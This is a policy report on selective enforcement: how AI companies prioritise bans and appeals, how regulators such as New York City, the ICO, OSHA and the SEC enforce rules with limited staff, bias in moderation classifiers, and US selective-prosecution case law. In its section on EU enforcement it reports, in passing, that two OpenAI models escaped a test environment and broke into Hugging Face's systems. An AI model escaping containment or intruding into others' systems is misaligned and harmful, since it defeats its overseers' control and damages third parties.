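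| A freelancer who has paid for two years | 15% | $2,000 | 15 | $20 |
| A deployer with 40 staff | 10% | $50,000 | 60 | $83 |

Ranking appeals by money alone would favour rich customers and miss some of the worst harm. Anyone the company has accused of child abuse or reported to the police should get a human reviewer quickly, even on a free account. So should people who depend on the service because of a disability, if they say so in the appeal.

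Appeals from free accounts would otherwise wait forever, so the company should also have staff read a random sample of them and let software answer the rest. The sample can reveal faults that affect many people, so when a reviewer overturns a ban, the company should look for other bans caused by the same rule or filter. If the filter was faulty, one review could restore thousands of accounts, including those of people who never appealed.

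The company can also reduce the harm done while people wait for an appeal decision. It can keep a suspended account's data until the appeal is over and let the owner download their conversations and files, unless these contain illegal or dangerous material. A freelancer who can recover a half-finished project loses much less from a mistaken ban, while a seller of fake reviews still loses the account.

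## What regulators can do when most firms do not comply

Unlike an AI company, which can see what its users ask for, a regulator often can't tell from outside whether a firm uses AI at all. This has hampered enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144, which since July 2023 has covered software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. Employers who use such a tool must have an independent auditor test it each year for differences by sex and race, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates about the tool. Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

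### New York's law on hiring tools

Few employers have visibly complied. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acting as job seekers looked up 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13.

When the students found no audit, the employer might have been breaking the law, using a tool the law didn't cover, or using no tool at all. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other evidence. Two employers could use the same software, and the law would cover only the one whose recruiters gave the score more weight. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers its tool.

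Employers also have a reason not to publish audits with poor results, which could prompt a discrimination claim. Such a claim can cost far more than the $547,500 a year the city could charge for one continuing violation. Nearly all the audits the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8, the level below which US regulators traditionally suspect discrimination. Employers with worse results may have kept them private.

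New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints to enforce Local Law 144, the city's AI hiring law. The New York State Comptroller examined the department's work up to June 2025 and called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors phoned in test complaints about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Even if the hotline had forwarded every complaint, the department might have received few, because applicants rarely know whether software ranked them.

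The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, some involving the independence or methods of the companies' auditors. All 32 companies had published audits, so the department was checking firms that had at least tried to comply. It was less likely to contact an employer that ignored the law entirely than one that posted a flawed audit.

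The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources made it rely mainly on complaints. Its lack of evidence is weak support for the first claim, since the complaint system lost most of the test calls. The department fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, but declined to search for violations proactively or to study why it received so few complaints. *Null Compliance* describes the law as giving the department no power to investigate proactively, while the Comptroller's auditors concluded that it allows proactive enforcement.

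Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers stopped using AI hiring tools, although the city had not brought any enforcement actions by September 2024. The law therefore discouraged some lawful uses before the city had punished anyone.

The department now has more money and staff, a research division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them.

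### Sweeps of website cookie banners

In a sweep, a regulator checks every firm on a list, whether or not anyone has complained. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, used sweeps to enforce its rules on advertising cookies, which websites store on visitors' devices to track them. It tested whether each site set these cookies before visitors had made a choice, whether rejecting them was as easy as accepting them, and whether the site set them without consent.

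In late 2023, the ICO began with the UK's 100 most popular websites and wrote to 53 of them (Slaughter and May, *The ICO's cookie focus is extending to ad tech*). Of those, 38 quickly changed their cookie banners and four more promised to do so within a month (GDPR Local, *ICO Targets Top 1,000 UK Websites for Cookie Compliance*). By January 2025, the ICO had assessed the top 200, raised concerns with 134 of them, and announced that it would extend the work to the top 1,000 (ICO, 2025).

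In December, the ICO (2025) reported that 979 of the 1,000 sites had passed their most recent test. Of these, 415 had passed without intervention, and 564 had failed at first and then changed after the ICO contacted them. The ICO sent letters, then opened investigations into sites that ignored them. Only 17 sites, about 3% of the 585 that initially failed, received a preliminary enforcement notice.

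Announcing the sweep doesn't seem to have been enough, since most sites acted only after the ICO wrote to them individually. If the 134 sites from the earlier stage are among the 585, then about 450 of the other 800 also failed their first test, many of them presumably after the announcement.

The results may not last. A web agency checked 200 household-name sites in 2026 and found 120 setting tracking cookies before visitors had consented, according to Decision Marketing's *Most top UK websites still breaching cookie regulations*. This doesn't directly conflict with the ICO's figure, because the agency chose different sites and counted cookies that measure website traffic. The agency may also gain business from worried website owners, and the ICO has an interest in reporting success. But a site can change its banner back in minutes, so the regulator has to keep testing.

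France's data regulator, the CNIL, took a similar approach from 2021. It sent formal notices to successive batches of organisations, giving them time to comply, and fined some of the largest companies, including Google and Facebook.

Sweeps suit rules that a regulator can test from outside a company. The ICO could check compliance with the cookie rules by visiting a website, while New York would have to learn how much weight a recruiter gives to a score. Some AI rules can also be checked from outside. Since August 2026, the EU has required chatbots to tell users that they are talking to an AI, so a small team could open a thousand chatbots and look for the message.

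### Publicising a few cases

A regulator can also reach more firms with each case by publicising it. Each year, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can inspect fewer than 1% of the eight million workplaces that it and its state counterparts oversee. In 2009, it told its regional offices to issue a press release whenever an inspection led to penalties of at least $40,000 in most regions or $45,000 in the rest. The offices sent these releases to local newspapers and trade publications.

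The economist Matthew Johnson used the cutoff as a natural experiment. Workplaces with penalties just above and just below it were much alike, but OSHA issued press releases only about those above it. Johnson compared other workplaces in the same industry near each group. A press release led to 73% fewer violations at those within five kilometres, and to fewer serious accidents.

Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) estimates that OSHA would need 210 more inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. A 2017 draft put the figure at 40 or more and described that as conservative. The size of the gain is therefore less certain than its direction, but even an effect equal to 40 inspections would be large for one press release.

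Publicizing safety violations worked only where unions were strong, according to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020). Workers there could use the news to demand safer conditions, while employers elsewhere had less to fear. If managers had mainly feared inspections, they should have responded whether or not unions were strong.

This makes the results harder to apply to AI. Job applicants who learn that a local employer uses a biased tool have little bargaining power, and most never deal with that employer again. Publicity may work better on companies that sell AI products to other businesses, because a hospital or bank can demand changes before it renews a contract. A regulator should also tell the violator's competitors and customers about the violation, as OSHA did through the trade press.

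### Watching past violators more closely

In 1988, the economist Winston Harrington offered an explanation for why many US firms obeyed pollution rules even though inspections were rare and fines were small. In his model, the regulator puts known violators on a separate list, inspects them more often, penalizes them more heavily, and removes them from the list when they comply.

Suppose complying costs a firm $1,000 a month. Each month the regulator inspects 2% of the firms on its ordinary list and moves any violators to a watch list without fining them. It also inspects 20% of the firms on the watch list each month and fines violators $4,000. The expected fine for a violator on the watch list is $800 a month, so breaking the rule still looks cheaper than complying.

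A firm on the watch list that passes an inspection returns to the ordinary list, where it can expect to violate the rule for about 50 months before an inspector catches it again. Complying while on the watch list costs the firm $200 a month more than risking the fine, for about five months on average. Once back on the ordinary list, it saves $800 a month by violating the rule. The prospect of getting off the watch list therefore persuades firms to comply when the fine alone would not.

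Firms on the ordinary list still break the rule, so only about one in 11 firms complies at any time. Maintaining that level takes 36 inspections a month for every 1,000 firms. If the regulator spread the same inspections evenly across all firms, the expected fine would be less than $150 and no firm would comply. Keeping firms on the watch list longer would raise compliance but require more inspections.

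Real watch lists can do better than this example if firms find being on the list burdensome in itself. In the 2020 version of their study of repeat air polluters, Blundell and colleagues estimated that pollution would do much more damage if regulators stopped escalating enforcement against repeat violators but kept total fines the same.

This approach requires a first violation. New York could start with the companies behind the 17 potential violations, but listing only firms that published audits would repeat the department's earlier mistake. The city would also have to include some firms that published nothing, perhaps by requiring a random sample of large employers to describe their hiring software. Targeted inspections did better in Gujarat, but New York doesn't yet know how many employers use the tools.

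### The messaging penalties on Wall Street

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has penalised firms across a whole industry for the same violation. Financial firms must keep records of business communications, but by 2021 staff at many of them were discussing work on WhatsApp and in private text messages that the firms did not save. The SEC began with a unit of JPMorgan in December 2021, then penalised other large banks, and later smaller brokers and investment advisers. Firms that reported themselves often paid less.

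The cases took fairly little work to prove. Investigators could ask a firm to collect work messages from the phones of a sample of senior staff, and missing records were enough to establish the violation. Each round of settlements also served as a warning to firms the SEC had not yet reached, much as a published queue would.

Starting with the largest firms showed the rest of the industry that no firm was too important to punish. When violations harm consumers, this approach also protects the most people per case. The ICO estimates that its work on the top 1,000 websites gave about 40 million people more control over how advertisers track them. But a small firm may not think a case against JPMorgan is relevant to it. The workplaces that responded to OSHA's press releases were near the one OSHA had named and in the same industry, so a regulator may persuade typical firms more effectively by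 including a few of them in its first round of cases.

Critics accused the SEC of making rules by enforcement. The duty to keep records was old, but the agency had not spelled out how far a firm had to go in policing business messages on employees' own phones. Many firms had already banned such messages and paid penalties because staff ignored the ban. Investment advisers added that their record-keeping rule covered only some kinds of messages. Firms had to work out the standard from privately negotiated settlements, whereas a formal rulemaking would have let them comment first.

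The SEC's defenders could reply that firms did not need a new rule to know that unsaved messages were missing from their records. That reply is weaker for a rule like New York's, because an employer may not know whether the law covers its software. When coverage is unclear, a regulator should publish examples of what it will treat as a violation before it imposes the first penalty.

### Time to fix a violation, or an immediate penalty

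Some laws require regulators to give violators time to comply before penalizing them. Under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and must first notify a firm and give it a set period to fix the problem. A firm that fixes the problem and confirms this in writing avoids a penalty.

Guaranteeing firms a chance to fix a violation before they are penalized saves the state time and protects firms that misunderstood the law. It also gives firms a reason to wait until the regulator contacts them. Suppose an annual audit costs an employer $20,000, and the employer has a 2% chance each year of receiving a notice. Waiting has an expected cost of $400, because the employer pays for the audit only if a notice arrives. Raising the penalty doesn't change this, and waiting remains cheaper unless a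 notice is certain.

Without that guarantee, a full year's penalty at New York's highest rate would be $547,500. At a 2% risk, the employer's expected penalty would be $10,950, which is still less than the cost of the audit, so immediate penalties would also fail at this level of enforcement. They would start to work once the risk passed about 3.7%.

One compromise is to give every firm until the same fixed date to comply. The EU did this with its rules for companies that supply general-purpose AI models. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Some firms may have done nothing until the second date, but after that none could gain by waiting to be caught. A regulator could also give each firm one chance to fix each kind of violation and penalise any repeat immediately.

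### Acting through a shared supplier

Many websites buy their cookie banners from specialist companies. The ICO approached the suppliers that served nearly 80% of the top 500 sites, and they changed their products to comply by default, so a new customer now gets a lawful banner without having to read the rules. The change probably explains part of the improvement the ICO recorded, though its figures can't separate the effect of the new defaults from that of the letters.

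New York's law puts duties only on employers, although most of them lease their hiring tools from vendors. The city has power over employers within its jurisdiction, but not over developers based elsewhere. According to *Null Compliance*, neither the employer nor its auditor usually has the access to a vendor's system and training data that an audit needs. A few vendors could probably do things that hundreds of employers can't do separately, such as add a notice to every job application their software processes. A regulator without power over vendors could still ask them to make changes, as the ICO did, or tell employers which vendors supply what the law requires.

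But a supplier can't control everything its customers do. It can't see how much weight a recruiter gives to a score, and customers can often turn off a default. The EU's transparency rules therefore give duties to both suppliers and the firms that use AI. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, explains that suppliers must put a machine-readable mark in AI-generated images, sound, video and text, while the firms that use AI must tell the public about deepfakes. A shop that uses cameras to read customers' expressions and choose advertisements for them must put up a sign. A regulator could check for the mark with one request to a supplier, but inspectors would have to visit the shops to check for signs.

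### Where AI enforcement stands in late 2026

The EU has the broadest new powers over AI companies. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from suppliers of general-purpose models, test the models, order changes, restrict a model's access to the market, and fine its supplier up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when these powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

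That is a small team, but there are far fewer large model suppliers than businesses using their models. According to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents suppliers, the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The office expected suppliers to have prepared their documents and appointed a representative. Suppliers could either sign the EU's voluntary code of practice or show that they met its three chapters in another way. Signing doesn't excuse a company from the law, but it gives the office a common standard to check against. Suppliers of the models with the greatest potential for widespread harm received extra questions.

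The office also opened separate channels for complaints from the public, reports from whistleblowers, and complaints from firms that build on the models. The whistleblower channel may prove the most useful, because employees can see what outsiders can't. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. By October, Euronews had described incidents at AI labs as the first enforcement test (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

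National authorities will have the harder job of policing the firms that use AI. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 member states had reportedly told the Commission their single point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025. The EU has also postponed its rules for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for stand-alone software and August 2028 for AI built into products that other laws already regulate. Stand-alone software includes most hiring tools, so European regulators have about a year to avoid New York's mistakes. They could use it to build a register of which employers use which tools, which they would need before starting a sweep.

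The United States relies more on states, cities and voluntary promises. Under the White House Accord of September 2026, AI companies agreed to measures that include outside auditors, and the White House said in December that six of them would hire auditors by the end of the month. Outside auditors can add capacity that a government lacks, but New York's experience is a reason for caution when the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor. Regulators still need enough staff to repeat a random sample of the audits themselves.

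## Who bears the burden of selective enforcement

A company that can't act on every violation has to choose which users to penalize, and those users can object for different reasons. One may have lost an account for something that thousands of others did without consequence. Another may belong to a group, such as speakers of a dialect, whose messages the company's software flags unusually often. A third may not know why the company picked them.

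A company can answer complaints about unequal treatment by announcing the order in which it will pursue violations and following it. But even when the company applies that order to everyone, enforcement can fall mostly on one group. Explaining each decision helps people contest it but doesn't make a bad selection method fairer.

### Why the IRS audited Black taxpayers more often

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else, even though it doesn't record taxpayers' race. They examined about 148 million returns and 780,000 audits, mostly for tax year 2014. They estimated the probability that each taxpayer was Black from their name and neighbourhood, then calculated a range for the true gap.

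Most of the gap arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for workers on low to moderate incomes. Black claimants were more likely to be audited than other claimants who owed about as much. To find out why, the researchers used data from random audits to simulate other ways of choosing the same number of claimants to audit.

| How the IRS chooses claimants to audit | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited |
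|---|---|---|
| Its actual methods | 3.00% | 1.04% |
| Largest predicted overclaims of tax credits | 2.84% | 1.09% |
| Largest actual overclaims, if it could know them | 2.31% | 1.23% |
| Largest predicted underpayment of any kind | 0.45% | 1.71% |
| Largest actual underpayment, if it could know it | 0.74% | 1.63% |

The IRS's main programme for these audits targeted wrongly claimed credits. A model the researchers trained to find such claims nearly reproduced the real racial gap, but one trained to find all unpaid tax reversed it. Black claimants more often made mistakes about which children they could claim, possibly because the rules stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child even if they help support that child. The claimants who owed the most were mainly business owners who hid enough income to seem poor enough for the credit, and few of them were Black.

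Poor predictions widened the gap. The IRS checks claims against birth records, for example, and those records lacked the father's details more often for children claimed by Black taxpayers.

The existing approach was also cheaper. Auditing a claimant with substantial business income cost about $370, compared with $23 for other claimants. The Treasury Department's *Letter from the Audit Disparities Fairness Tax Administration Subcommittee* (2024) adds that Congress and two government watchdogs had pushed the IRS to audit the credit more. But Elzayn and colleagues estimated that looking for all unpaid tax would bring in far more than the extra audits cost.

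The IRS has since cut the number of these audits, introduced a new scoring model and begun testing two others. As of May 2025, it had not set measurable goals for reducing the racial gap, according to *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025), a report by TIGTA, the inspector general who oversees the agency.

An AI company makes a similar choice when it decides what its reviewers should look for. If it rewards them for the number of violations they confirm, they will favour small cases that are easy to prove, and the people in those cases may not be the ones who do the most harm.

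### How enforcement data steer later enforcement

Enforcers find violations where they look, so if they use past records to decide where to look next, they can keep returning to the same places. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models an officer who divides time between two neighbourhoods according to the crimes recorded in each. If both have the same crime rate, the long-run split depends on the initial records and luck. If the officer has a 10% chance of finding a crime on each visit to one neighbourhood and an 11% chance in the other, the officer eventually goes only to the second.

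The same could happen to an AI company that divides its reviews between two groups of users of equal size. Suppose 10% of accounts in one group and 11% in the other break a rule, and each month the company allocates reviews in proportion to the violations it found in each group the month before. If the reviews are evenly split at first, the group with the higher rate would receive 91% of them after two years, although it commits 52% of the violations.

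The company can avoid this by dividing the violations it finds in each group by the number of accounts it reviewed there. Ensign and colleagues suggest an equivalent correction for police. If officers spend 90% of their time in one area, the system should discard 90% of the crimes they discover there. In simulations using data from Oakland, California, the uncorrected system eventually sent every patrol to a neighbourhood that should have received 57% of them, while the corrected one settled near the right share. Crime reports from residents reduced the error but didn't remove it.

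That correction assumes that officers find crime equally well in both places. If a company's classifier misses more violations in one language, counting violations per account reviewed won't reveal them, but the random sample described earlier would.

Random checks also let an enforcer detect when conditions have changed. *Predictive Enforcement* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2024) presents a theoretical model in which police who go only where they currently expect enough crime stop learning about other places, and can over-police neighbourhoods already known for crime. If they learn about crime only from their own patrols, they do no better in the long run than police who ignore the data. The best policy in the model sends some patrols to places that don't yet seem to justify them.

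In tests on IRS data, Henderson, Chugg and colleagues (2022, *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*) found that even a small amount of random selection greatly reduced errors in estimating how much tax people underpay. Random audits burden honest taxpayers by requiring them to produce documents, while an AI company's random reviews reduce innocent users' privacy somewhat but usually take none of their time.

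### Classifiers that misread languages and dialects

A classifier can treat groups differently even if the company reviews them equally often. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that models trained on common hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026). In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested one widely used open model and found that it rated text in African American English 1.8 times as toxic as text in standard American English.

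Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, tested five commercial moderation services, including OpenAI's, and found that they often relied on words such as "black" to predict hate speech. The services wrongly flagged posts arguing against hate and content about Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people.

Telling a newer model more about the rule may not solve the problem. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight AI systems on 300 posts containing slurs that the targeted communities sometimes use with pride or affection. None of the systems reliably agreed with community members' judgments of how each post used the word, and all did worst on language that Black communities had reclaimed. Adding explicit definitions changed the systems' explanations more than their decisions.

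Across languages, the larger gap may be in the violations that a classifier misses. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for a company that builds safety systems, tested five open systems in 11 languages. One of the more capable, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, produced these results:

| Language | Harmless statements wrongly flagged | Hateful statements without slurs or insults missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% |
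| Arabic | 29% | 63% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% | 77% |

People who write hateful statements in English would face far more enforcement than those who write them in Hindi, and the targets of hate in Hindi would get the least protection. The rates would differ in ordinary use, because the harmless statements resembled hateful ones and the developers built the model to screen chatbot requests. A classifier for fraud or hacking may also make different mistakes. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) reports that chatbots' own safeguards tended to be only slightly weaker outside English.

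A company should measure both kinds of error in each language, with enough cases to tell a real gap from chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that if a system had the same 10% error rate in ten languages, testing 100 cases in each would show a gap of about nine percentage points between the best and worst by chance. With about 200 cases per language, a company would have an 80% chance of detecting a language whose error rate was ten points higher.

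If the classifier in the earlier example wrongly flagged 2% of innocent accounts in one language instead of 1%, fewer than a third of its flags in that language would be correct. The company could require a person to check those flags before it punishes anyone.

### Locations, shared connections and legitimate research

Some rules burden people because of who or where they are. Under Anthropic's rule on unsupported regions, a firm can lose access because of who owns it, even if it never misused Claude, and it can't regain access by behaving better. Anthropic may have legal or security reasons for the rule, but the burden is the same for a firm that did nothing harmful.

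Blocking a shared internet address can punish innocent users along with violators. Suppose a company blocks any address where it finds five violators, and 1% of users break the rule. A family of four can never reach the limit. A university with 2,000 users behind one address would have about 20 violators, so about 1,980 innocent people would lose access. A limit based on the share of users at an address who break the rule would avoid this.

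OpenAI's mistaken suspension of a security researcher is a single case, so it can't show how often legitimate research leads to a ban. Approval programmes protect those who qualify, which leaves more of the remaining risk with students and self-taught researchers. A company could publish how often its reviewers reverse cybersecurity bans, with separate figures for approved and unapproved users.

### Are large customers treated more gently?

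Anthropic's filing shows that an AI company has a financial reason to go easy on large customers, but not whether the company spared anyone.

Enforcement procedures differ between businesses and individuals. OpenAI gives developers a warning and a deadline before it cuts off their access to GPT-5, while many people who lost ChatGPT accounts in November 2026 said they received no email. A slower process is reasonable when a ban would also hurt a deployer's innocent customers. It is harder to justify for a large customer that uses the model only for itself.

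Large customers can also benefit from an apparently neutral ranking. The scoring formula from the Lima experiment divides by the work that a case requires. If a customer's lawyers turn a 12-hour case into a 40-hour one, the case's score falls by 70%, although the harm is the same. The company can prevent this by using a standard number of hours for each type of violation, but it will then close fewer cases.

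To check for favouritism, the company could compare customers who committed the same violation and had similar records but spent different amounts. If those who spent more kept their accounts more often or for longer, revenue may be influencing enforcement. Hiding each customer's spending from reviewers would remove one source of influence.

### Is it unfair to go first?

Concentrated enforcement deliberately treats similar violators differently. In the earlier example, the company threatens 15,000 of its 100,000 violators each month. People in the first group have to stop, while those in the last group carry on for another six months, gaining $10 a month. Businesses may lose more if rivals who haven't been threatened yet undercut them.

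Whether selective enforcement wrongs anyone depends partly on whether a guilty person has a right to the leniency that others receive. Philosophers have argued about this in the case of capital punishment. Ernest van den Haag held that one murderer escaping punishment does not reduce another's guilt. Stephen Nathanson answered with the example of a teacher who fails one student for plagiarism but, out of sympathy, passes two others who also plagiarized. The student deserved to fail, but the teacher still acted unjustly because the reason for treating the students differently had nothing to do with the plagiarism.

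Nathanson's argument suggests that a company needs a good reason for the order in which it pursues violators. Starting with those who do the most harm meets that requirement, as long as the company measures harm equally well in every group. If violators do similar harm, a lottery gives each the same chance of being pursued first. Starting with the people least able to resist would be much harder to defend.

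Prior warning and a way to comply reduce what the first group to face enforcement loses. People who heed the notice keep their accounts and lose only the chance to keep breaking the rule for as long as everyone else.

If the company reaches every group, the remaining difference is timing, worth at most $60 per person in this example. Over the same seven months, thin enforcement would impose about 7,000 bans costing $200 each, while nearly everyone else kept breaking the rule.

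This defence fails if the company stops after the second group because its priorities change. A company that can't promise to reach everyone should say so, and should choose a group whose violations are harmful enough to justify acting against it alone. The defence also doesn't apply to innocent people whom a classifier wrongly places in the first group, since they have no violation to stop.

### Does fair procedure make people comply?

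The psychologist Tom Tyler argued in *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) that people obey authorities they regard as legitimate, and that legitimacy depends heavily on fair treatment. People want a chance to give their side, a neutral decision, respect, and reason to trust the decision-maker's motives. Tyler's evidence came from interviews with Chicago residents.

*Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (Grimm, 2026) applies similar standards to automated punishments, including one that Grimm received. In October 2021, Twitter locked Grimm's account seconds after Grimm tweeted about looking forward to oil executives facing capital punishment. Grimm found the written rule clear and helpful, but the appeal form allowed only about as much text as a tweet, and the rejection email was a template that nobody had filled in. After waiting three weeks for an answer to a second appeal, Grimm gave up and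 pressed a single button to withdraw the appeal, admit the violation and delete the tweet.

Companies that use AI models as moderators can make their decisions even harder to contest. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) notes that some moderators may keep their instructions to the model secret to prevent evasion. A company can keep those instructions secret and still tell users why it acted against them now.

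The evidence that fairness increases compliance is weaker than the theory suggests. In a 2017 review of the research, Daniel Nagin and Cody Telep objected that law-abiding people may simply think better of the police, and that interviews can't rule this out.

Experiments have produced mixed results. In Queensland, Australia, police at random breath-test checkpoints followed a script to explain the test and invite drivers' views. Drivers who heard it thought better of the police. In a similar trial in Scotland, drivers' trust and satisfaction fell relative to the comparison group. Neither result shows whether the drivers went on to obey the law.

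David Weisburd and colleagues reported a more direct test in 2022. They gave some officers patrolling high-crime streets in three US cities intensive training in fair treatment. Those officers made fewer arrests, and crime on their streets fell relative to streets where officers did not get the training. But residents did not see the police as more legitimate, so the training may have worked for a reason other than the one Tyler proposed.

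An AI company can't assume that the same training would help its support staff, because users rarely meet its employees. It could test fair procedure by giving a random half of warned users a specific explanation and an easy way to reply, then comparing how many in each half break the rule again. Organised resellers probably won't care how politely the company treats them, but a deployer that wants to keep its account might. Wrongly flagged users benefit from the chance to reply even if compliance doesn't change.

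## Legal limits on selective enforcement

Enforcing a policy against some violators first is not unlawful just because they may think it unfair. An enforcer's freedom to choose whom to act against depends mainly on whether it is a public agency or a company. Constitutional and administrative law limit public agencies, while AI companies are bound mostly by their own contracts and, in the EU, by laws on how online services must treat users.

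### A US agency's freedom not to act

US courts rarely order a federal agency to enforce a law. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners sentenced to die by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to act against the use of drugs it had never approved for that purpose, and the FDA refused. The Court held that judges should presume they can't review such a refusal. It reasoned that an agency knows better than a judge whether it would win a case and whether its staff could achieve more on another one. It also reasoned that an agency that declines to act isn't using its power against anyone.

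Congress can take this freedom away. Under one labour law, the Secretary of Labor "shall" sue over a union election after finding probable cause of a violation, and before the FDA case the Court had let a union member challenge a refusal to sue. In the FDA case, the Court left open whether judges could step in when an agency's policy of non-enforcement is so extreme that the agency abandons its duties. *Law Enforcement as Political Question* (2025) finds that the Court still hasn't made clear whether the executive has absolute authority not to enforce the law.

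A regulator that starts with the 50 largest lenders because it has only 12 investigators is therefore legally safe, since it is just deciding how to use its staff. Announcing that it would never enforce the rule would come closer to abandoning its duties. This case law covers federal agencies, but state law governs the New York City department that enforces the hiring law.

### Acting against one firm among many violators

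In *Moog Industries, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court refused to delay enforcement against two firms until their competitors faced the same restriction. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had ordered Moog Industries and C. E. Niehoff & Co. to stop price discrimination, which means charging competing customers different prices. Both firms asked for the delay, and Niehoff said it would otherwise go out of business. The Court held that the FTC decides how to spend its money and whether to deal with an industry all at once, and that courts should overturn its choice only for a "patent abuse of discretion".

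The U.S. Supreme Court went further in *Federal Trade Commission v. Universal-Rundle Corp.* (1967). Universal-Rundle, which made plumbing fixtures, had 5.75% of the market, compared with 32% for its largest competitor, and had lost money for three years. The FTC ordered it to stop giving some customers discounts of about 10% on full truckloads when competing customers couldn't afford to buy that much. The firm produced evidence that its main competitors were giving discounts of about 18%, and an appeals court put the order on hold until the FTC had investigated the industry.

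The Supreme Court reversed that decision. Truckload discounts are illegal only if they harm competition among the customers, and Universal-Rundle hadn't shown that its competitors' discounts did. It also hadn't mentioned those discounts during the four years the case was pending. Even if it had proved that every competitor was breaking the law, the FTC would not necessarily have had to delay enforcement. But the Court said the FTC may not "arbitrarily destroy one of many law violators in an industry".

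If a regulator, rather than an AI company, were pursuing the 25 tenant-screening firms described earlier, it could start with the firm that rejects the most applicants, even if that firm lost business to the other 24. It would be much closer to the legal limit if it picked the smallest firm because that firm couldn't afford a lawyer, and the case put it out of business.

### What a challenger has to prove

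The US Constitution also requires governments to give people the equal protection of the laws. In the 1880s, San Francisco allowed laundries in wooden buildings only with the consent of the city's supervisors. The supervisors refused Yick Wo, Wo Lee and 200 other Chinese applicants, but let 80 people who weren't Chinese run the same business under similar conditions. The city jailed Yick Wo and Wo Lee for operating without consent. In *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886), the U.S. Supreme Court ordered their release and held that officials can violate the Constitution by applying a fair-looking law unequally.

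Few challengers have evidence that strong. In 1980, the US government required young men to register for a possible military draft, and an estimated 674,000 didn't. The government pursued only men who reported themselves or were reported by others. One of them, David Wayte, had written to the President to say he would not register. By the time he challenged his prosecution, the government had indicted 13 men, or about one in 52,000 of those who hadn't registered. All 13 had openly opposed registration.

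In *Wayte v. United States* (1985), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the prosecution. A challenger has to prove two things:

- The policy had a discriminatory effect, meaning that the government spared similar people outside the challenger's group.
- The government had a discriminatory purpose, meaning that it chose the policy at least partly because of its effect on the group. Knowing about the effect is not enough.

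Wayte proved neither. The government had treated everyone in its file alike. It wrote to them, usually sent FBI agents to talk to them, and prosecuted only men who still refused to register after a grace period. The Court also accepted the government's reasons for the policy. The file saved a costly search, the men's letters were strong evidence that they had broken the law on purpose, and prosecuting well-known refusers would deter others. A regulator that relies on complaints and warns people before penalising them could give similar reasons.

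Most challengers fail before they reach a full hearing, because the evidence they need is in the government's files. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), defendants charged with crack cocaine offences said prosecutors had chosen them because they were Black, and asked for the government's records. The Court required them first to produce credible evidence that prosecutors could have charged similar suspects of other races and had not. Critics reply that this makes many valid claims impossible to prove, since there is no public list of people the government decided not to charge. In *United States v. Bass* (2002), a death-penalty case, the Court reversed an order to hand over records because national statistics showing that prosecutors charged Black defendants more often did not show how they had treated similar white defendants.

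Someone who belongs to no particular group can still bring a "class of one" claim. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village refused to connect Grace Olech's home to the water supply unless she granted it a 33-foot easement, although it asked similar owners for only 15 feet. The U.S. Supreme Court held that she could sue by alleging that the village had deliberately treated her differently with no rational basis. Araiza (2013) observes in *Flunking the Class-of-One* that the justices appeared to think this uncontroversial.

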